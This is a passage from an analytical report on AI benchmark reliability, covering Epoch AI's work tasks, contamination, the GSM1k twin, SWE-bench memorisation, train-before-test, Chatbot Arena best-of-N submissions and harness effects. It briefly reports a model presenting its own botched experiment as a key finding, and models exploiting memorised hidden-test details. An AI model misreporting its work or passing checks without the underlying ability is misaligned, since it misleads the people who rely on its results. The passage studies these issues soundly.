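A much larger disagreement appeared when Epoch AI tested models on the kind of work its own employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, whose tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects, writing code and analysing data. Unlike most benchmark questions, these tasks required the model to gather context and use tools. The round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

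Epoch AI graded each piece of work against a rubric listing what it would expect from a human employee. The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, and at 100% Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. Hong and colleagues still regard this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have satisfied the easier items.

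*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, whose work was again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's general index.

Compared with the previous versions tested in October, Fable gained 17 points on the work tasks, while Astra's average stayed the same. Both models improved on the general index. Fable 5.2 reached a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored close to that. If the tasks and grading were comparable in the two rounds, whatever raised Astra's benchmark scores did not help it with Epoch AI's work.

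The obvious explanation is that the index leaves out skills that this work requires, such as judging which findings matter. Hong found that models struggled with this, tended to reuse existing ideas, and tended to settle for their first attempt. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Benchmark questions with a single correct answer rarely expose these habits.

Chance could account for some of the gap, because there were only 11 tasks. How much depends on how consistent Fable's lead was. If its lead varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a 95% confidence interval for an average lead of 17 points would run from about 4 to 30. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would run from about −3 to 37, a range that includes zero. These intervals would apply only to more tasks of the same kind, and Epoch AI is one research organisation with its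 own standards and preferences for charts.

Another test of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but noted that Astra was bad at software engineering.

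The models are level on one index, Fable is well ahead on one set of work tasks, and Astra leads on another. All of these results can be correct, because each averages over a different mix of tasks. They are good evidence that "real work" is too broad a category to have a single winner, but much weaker evidence about which abilities explain the gaps, since the tests also differ in grading and model setup.

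### What better tests can restore

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that this shows only that some tests are too easy, too small, badly marked or too narrow. People can fix all of those faults, so they don't count against testing itself.

Making a test harder can make it much better at distinguishing models. On sound questions, the best model and one of its rivals are at 99% and 98%. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the same difference in capability would put them at about 67% and 50% on a harder benchmark with the same slope. With 190 to 200 questions, the gap grows from 0.8 standard errors to about 3.5, so the harder test would almost always put them in the right order.

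Some recent benchmarks still leave room for higher scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% at the benchmark's release in early November. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, well enough for a paying client to accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

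When scores are very low, however, noise can again hide the difference between models. If each of the 206 tasks in GDPx were scored as pass or fail, a model at 12% would have passed about 25. The standard error of the gap between it and a model at 9% would be three points, as large as the gap itself. A test is most informative for comparing two models when each passes about half the tasks, but models improve too quickly for any test to stay in that range for long.

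Designers can respond by replacing parts of a test as models master them. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly, rotating hidden subsets and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. Epoch AI does something similar with its work tasks, and dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Averages from before and after such a change are not fully comparable.

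A benchmark can cover more fields, but somebody must decide which to include and how much each should count. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. An investor may well prefer to choose by expected earnings and a labour ministry by share of the economy, and the two methods could rank different models first. Publishing a separate score for each field avoids the dispute about weights but doesn't produce a single ranking.

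Building better benchmarks is probably the least controversial remedy. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability they want to measure, test its components separately, sample tasks that represent the whole field and analyse the errors models make. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

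These repairs would give a much better measure of which model is ahead, on what kind of task, and by how much, but they would help only a little in explaining why. Suppose a test with thousands of sound and representative tasks confirmed that Fable 5.2 is 17 points better than GPT-6.2 Astra at research work. The scores would be the same whether Anthropic had trained its model on more research work, the model was better at checking what it had done, or it spent longer on each task.

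Studying the errors narrows the possible explanations. In the October round, Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other language models. It gave those models too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Perhaps it had no good estimate of how many tokens they needed, or perhaps it had one but never looked into the empty answers. A more detailed rubric would record both mistakes, but to find out which one caused the failure, someone would have to rerun the task and either give GPT-6 Astra the right token budget or tell it to investigate the empty answers.

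## Contamination and training for the test

Even a large, sound and representative test can favour a model whose training prepared it for that test. Contamination means that the training data included benchmark questions or answers. Training on the test task means that the data included similar material but not the questions themselves. Two models could get the same score, one through contamination and the other through training on the test task, and the scores alone would not show which was which.

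Leaked answers raise a model's score only on leaked questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Suppose a model that would score 75% unaided on a 500-question benchmark has memorised the answers to 60 of the questions. It would have got about 45 of those right anyway, so the leak adds about 15 correct answers and raises the score to 78%. For a model that would score 95% unaided, the same leak adds about three correct answers, or 0.6 points. Strong models therefore gain less from the same leak, although they may also remember more. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination.

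Practice can help a model with every question of the same kind, and the benefit may carry over to real work. That makes it much harder to say whether a performance gap from practice is unfair.

### How researchers look for leaked questions

Developers usually search their training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark. OpenAI looked for matches of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training models to work at a command line, describes a more thorough search. It checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. However, only someone with the training data can run such a search, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that string matching misses paraphrased questions.

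Outsiders can instead give a model the opening of a question and see whether it completes the rest. If the model reproduces a detail that it could not have guessed, it has almost certainly seen the text. But a model that fails may still have learned the answer without being able to recite the wording. A related check measures the probability a model assigns to the benchmark's text, which tends to be higher if the model trained on it. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this signal can be weak in modern models, and small changes of wording can alter the result. *Beyond the Black Box* says that later training on human feedback can erase the signal.

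A third approach is to write a second version of the benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much worse on the new version, contamination or training for the test probably raised its score on the original. This only works if the new questions are as hard and as sound as the old ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* examined school maths problems altered by adding a remark that was supposed to be irrelevant. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to do worse on them, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero on the problems where the remark really was irrelevant.

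Testers can also use questions published after a model's training ended, such as problems from a recent competition. These cannot have been in the model's training data, but older problems that need the same solution may have been. This year's competition may also be harder than last year's, and its problems will soon be in newer models' training data.

Keeping a benchmark private helps, but its questions can still leak indirectly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that a model may pick them up from data that others collected or by training on another model's outputs. The paper also cites audits that found contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, and in up to 91.8% of popular multilingual benchmarks for other models. These percentages measure exposure and can't be subtracted from a score, because a model may have got many of the exposed questions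 right even if it had never seen them.

### The GSM1k twin

The best-known twin is GSM1k, which Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how human writers produced 2,108 new problems without using language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further audit, it kept the 1,205 problems whose answers best matched the size of those in GSM8K.

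The new test, GSM1k, closely matched GSM8K. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Even so, some models scored up to eight points lower on it. For two tests of about 1,200 questions each and a model that gets roughly 75% right, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so chance could reasonably explain a drop of two or three points but is very unlikely to explain a drop of eight. The pattern across related models is more convincing than any single model's drop. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the twin, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little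 or no drop.

The leading developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been good enough at school maths that leaked answers made no difference. Hugh Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The arithmetic of the 60 leaked questions also supports this explanation.

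Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more on the twin, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Hugh Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected similar problems or had kept whichever version of a model scored best on benchmarks, either of which would raise a GSM8K score without any leaked questions.

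### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

The strongest recent evidence of contamination concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

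OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized each task. GPT-5 was given the task and its official solution, and had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new detail appeared, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

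The benchmark's faulty tests made this knowledge more useful. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced the parameter around that time, which indicated what the tests would require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, those tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

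Subtracting all 6.2 points would be wrong, because GPT-5.2 may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code. Exposure in all three models also doesn't explain a gap between any two of them, because it doesn't show how many more tasks one model memorized than the other. A model that can reproduce one fix may have memorized ten others or several hundred.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation later that year because it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best model had by then passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could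 pass, which may account for most of the ten points, but a model could also have passed broken tasks by remembering their fixes.

### Reworded questions that filters miss

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They could do this because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. They searched all the data from its later training and a 1% sample of the earlier data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for the closest matches in meaning. They then used a language model to judge whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other.

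The researchers found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Standard filters caught very few of them. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's data also contained exact copies of about half of another benchmark, ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3's developers had filtered for them. The developers have since fixed the error.

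Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half. Its score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half used for training and to 87.3% on the other half. Training on reworded puzzles raised the score about as much as training on exact copies. Other texts on similar subjects barely changed it, so the gain depended on training on the same kind of problem.

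This is a serious problem for twin tests, because the unseen half of MuSR works like a twin. Someone who compared the two halves would find a gap of 0.6 points and might conclude that the model had no special help, even though training on the copies had raised its scores on both halves by 21 points. The small drops of leading models on GSM1k are therefore good evidence against simple memorisation but weak evidence against practice.

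In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR puzzles, using four versions of each puzzle in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the puzzles. Four copies of each puzzle per 10,000 examples matches the rate the team estimated for MBPP. But together the copies made up 5% of a small training set, so the gain could be quite different in the much larger training set of a leading model.

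The benefit of this practice elsewhere is less clear. Olmo 3's scores on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed flat, but they were close to chance throughout, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised its score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the practice seems to have taught it something broader than how to pass one test, at least in programming.

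### How much of the newer models' lead was practice

*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this kind of practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. In late 2023, developers began to report mixing questions and answers into a model's initial, general training. Some also tried several mixtures of data and chose between them by benchmark scores, which can prepare a model for a test even if nobody deliberately added test-like material.

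Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on MMLU and GSM8K. They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in training. They fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the level at which models begin to do better than guessing, α is how quickly accuracy then rises, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was just over 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

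They then gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the differences that still remained between the two groups were small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

The lead could have vanished simply because extra training makes models more alike, so the researchers tried to produce the lead themselves. They gave task training to a copy of each older model, and the copies moved ahead of the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the originals and copies then received the same further training, the difference vanished again.

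Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, testers usually don't show a model the list of options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and take the most probable as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but a large lead appeared on the same questions when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. When they tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead disappeared. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

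Training for the test also affected how models ranked. The adjustment moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and moved one by 21. Qwen 1.5 had looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computation, but after the adjustment all three families followed nearly the same trend.

The conclusion is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Most people would agree that picking a letter from a list is not part of knowing law or chemistry. But 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model maths, so the newer models could have been better at it before the older ones caught up. The experiment identifies the cause of the 19-point gap quite convincingly, but it doesn't show that the gap was an illusion.

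Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to detect and forbid it.

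### Rankings after equal preparation

If rankings are distorted because some models have trained more for a test than others, giving every model the same training for each test should make benchmarks agree more on how models rank. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They used 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples, covering language, common sense, science, maths and medicine. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using questions outside the test to choose the best training settings, which produced 1,464 trained models.

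Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this means the average share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
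|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between all benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First component's share of the variance, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

These results strengthen the case for measuring capability with a single number. Much of the apparent difference in talents between these models came from differences in preparation. The remaining general component rose with the amount of computation used in training. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues conclude that one underlying factor dominates what they call a model's potential.

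The agreement seems to reflect an order that existed before the extra training. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and a collection of scientific papers, using only material written after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78.

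A single factor in these data need not be a single ability. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger than another will probably do better at almost everything. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests and include none of the long tasks on which leading models now differ. The result also doesn't show whether the deep or the contingent reading is correct, because equalising specialised training would leave mostly general differences under either reading.

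Agreement matters to Hardt because he values benchmarks more for their rankings than for their absolute scores. Older benchmarks whose rankings carried over well, such as ImageNet, came with a training set that everyone used, but each language model developer now chooses its own data. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues' method, train-before-test, restores a shared training set by training every model on the same data before testing it.

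They also answer the objection that users don't need consistent rankings because they can pick the benchmark closest to their own work. Benchmarks for the same skill often give different rankings of models as released, and none matches a particular job exactly. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, and a buyer would pay much less for a lead of 78% over 77% than for one of 78% over 40%. Explaining a gap also requires knowing its size, so the scores after equal training are worth reporting along with the ranking.

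### What equal training leaves unsettled

Train-before-test, which gives every model the same training before the test, is the strongest way to repair benchmarking because it removes one possible cause of a gap and measures what remains. It may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, train-before-test has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

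Giving both models equal training does little about contamination, however. If one model has memorised 60 test answers, training both on other questions will not give the other model those answers. Testers would need new questions as well as equal training.

It also depends on suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. If two models are only a few points apart, the choice of training data could easily decide which one scores higher.

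Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards it for matching its most common answer to each. This resembles training on the test, but models trained on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half.

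Wang and Heckel applied the method to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After the practice, the lead almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model and stayed ahead. Its remaining lead points to an advantage that brief practice could not supply, so the method can also help identify differences that it does not erase.

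The method requires fine-tuning each model, which developers of closed models often don't make easy. Outsiders therefore can't use it to settle most disputes about the models at the top of the leaderboards. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this and hope the method will encourage them to offer fine-tuning. The method is also expensive, although fewer benchmarks may be enough if their rankings agree.

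Even where the method works, the test then measures how well a model could perform after training instead of how well it performs as released. Suppose one model scores 78% and another 75%, and both reach 85% after the same preparation. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents has no reason to prefer the first model, but a company that will use the model as released should still choose it, because customers will benefit from the training it has already had.

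## Gamed scores and unequal test conditions

Even with equal training and new questions, a developer can publish a higher score without having a more capable model. It can test many versions and report only the best result, tune the style of the answers to please the judges, or choose favourable test conditions. Some of these practices are gaming, which means raising a score without raising the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Others are reasonable but still prevent a fair comparison of published scores.

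### Publishing the best of many attempts

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private model versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March. A developer could see how voters rated each version, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models in the arena, as the paper discloses.

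This practice raises ratings because any rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model, and each copy's rating has a standard error of σ. The best rating will exceed the model's true strength by an average of

c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 11 points, and 3,000 votes give about six. The best copy's expected bonus is then:

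| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real variants differ in strength, so choosing the top scorer also finds real improvements. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 11 points, the top scorer of ten after 1,000 votes each will appear about 24 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. New votes gradually reduce the luck, to about six points if the site pools the 1,000 old votes with 1,000 new ones.

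Singh and colleagues tried this in the real arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, and a gap that size often arises by chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

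Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was not unusual. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower of two scores for equally good models benefits from this noise. The paper's simulation is inconsistent about the size of the benefit, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Those gains would require the variants' ratings to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

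Arena's estimate is close to the 14 points in the table and is probably the better guide to how much luck contributes. Eleven points would raise an expected win rate only from 50% to 51.6%. But in November 2026, the top two models on the leaderboard were seven points apart, so an 11-point bonus could decide first place. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena said it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

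The two sides also disagree about whether developers had equal access. Arena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

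Developers whose models appear more often in the arena also see more of its visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected that an 8.8% share for open models left out open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. Their combined 38.6% is close to Arena's figure, but it was spread over 124 models.

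To estimate how much the arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts on which another language model judges the answers. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

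Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the arena. The copies may also have become better at answering open requests, which MMLU does not measure. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and arena rankings, but a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on arena prompts.

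Retiring old models can distort ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped collecting votes on 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. A retired model's rating is based on the prompts people sent while it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was unusually good at Russian would probably be underrated today. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

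### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of style

In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had an arena rating of 1417, but the version people could download was different. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). Meta's announcement, also quoted by Willison, used the word "experimental" but put the rating beside claims about the released model.

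The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and tested the downloadable version. The downloadable version placed 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

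The rating accurately recorded voters' preference for those answers, but it was misleading as a rating of the model people could use, and perhaps as a measure of how good the answers were. Voters can quickly see that an answer is long and well organised, but checking its facts takes work. The same doubt about answer quality applies whenever preference training raises a rating, as it did for a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with a method called SimPO.

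Arena's style adjustment adds measured features of the answers, such as length and the number of headings, to the Bradley-Terry regression. With one style feature, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γx)))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, x is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. The regression can estimate γ because a model's answers vary in style. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, γ is positive. The adjusted ratings use only a and b.

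Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points. A's answers are typically one unit longer, and γ is 0.25. The unadjusted difference in strength is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16. At equal length, A would lead by 27 points and win about 54% of the time.

The adjustment can't remove the effects of unmeasured traits, such as flattery or a confident tone. It may also remove too much, because a longer answer may win by covering a step that the shorter one left out, and the regression would then count that useful content as style. A more direct test would be to have A answer at B's usual length and collect new votes. If A still won 60% of the time, length would not explain its lead.

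### The same model under different test conditions

Test conditions matter most for agents, whose scores also depend on the harness, or scaffold, which determines what the model can remember and do.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, OpenAI's September 2026 launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. Astra used OpenAI's own harness, while Sol used the benchmark's standard one. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55 when both models use that harness.

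OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again and again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

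Reasoning effort also affected Astra's results, but less than the harness did. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The best run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

Other models may gain as much from a better harness. Strands Agents reports that, in its own run, its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 30.2%, so much of its apparent 70-point deficit to Astra may come from the harness. With the standard harness, the deficit is about 32 points.

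There are good arguments for both kinds of harness. ARC Prize wants every model to use the same minimal interface, and believes a future general intelligence should succeed with it. OpenAI argues that its models train with retained reasoning and work that way in its products. A common harness can also favour some models if others were trained with one that works differently. According to an announcement quoted by Willison, Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 with Meta's own coding program so that the two would perform best together. A buyer who will use that program should test the model with it, but a researcher comparing models should try each one in several harnesses.

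### Checking the September 2026 tables

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within days of one another in September 2026, and each published a table of comparisons. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that these tables mixed new tests with scores taken from rivals and public leaderboards. Some figures for the same model and benchmark disagree widely:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta, as cited by Marie |
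|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

According to the notes, OpenAI and Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, under different conditions, which explains part of the disagreement between their results. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that works without internet access, and Anthropic used a newer version of the task files. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 72.6%, ahead of Opus 5. Comparing that score with Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 would put Opus 5 ahead instead.

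On AutomationBench, Meta reports much higher scores than Anthropic for both Opus 5 and Sol, but a smaller gap between the two models. Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's, so subtracting a constant from Meta's scores would not make the tables agree.

Safeguards can also produce a gap between two identical networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, a difference of about two standard errors. When Fable's safeguards intervened, an older and weaker model completed the task, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On OSWorld 2.0, any task where the safeguards intervened scored zero. Fable's score is the right one for most customers, but Mythos's better measures what the network can do.

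Prompts also affect scores. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is helpful. OpenAI ran Astra with an instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files, and says it did not optimise this instruction for the benchmark. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced out-of-scope changes by Fable 5.1, but published the score from a run without it. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.5% to 63.6% on the larger version of the benchmark. The difference in prompts could easily account for that 0.9-point lead.

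More computing power also does not always raise a score. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort because at higher settings it made more changes that nobody had requested, even though it completed more tasks correctly. OpenAI says its table reports the maximum score at any effort, which again raises the problem of choosing the best of several noisy results. If five settings are equally good and each score has independent noise of two points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

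### Agents that satisfy the checker

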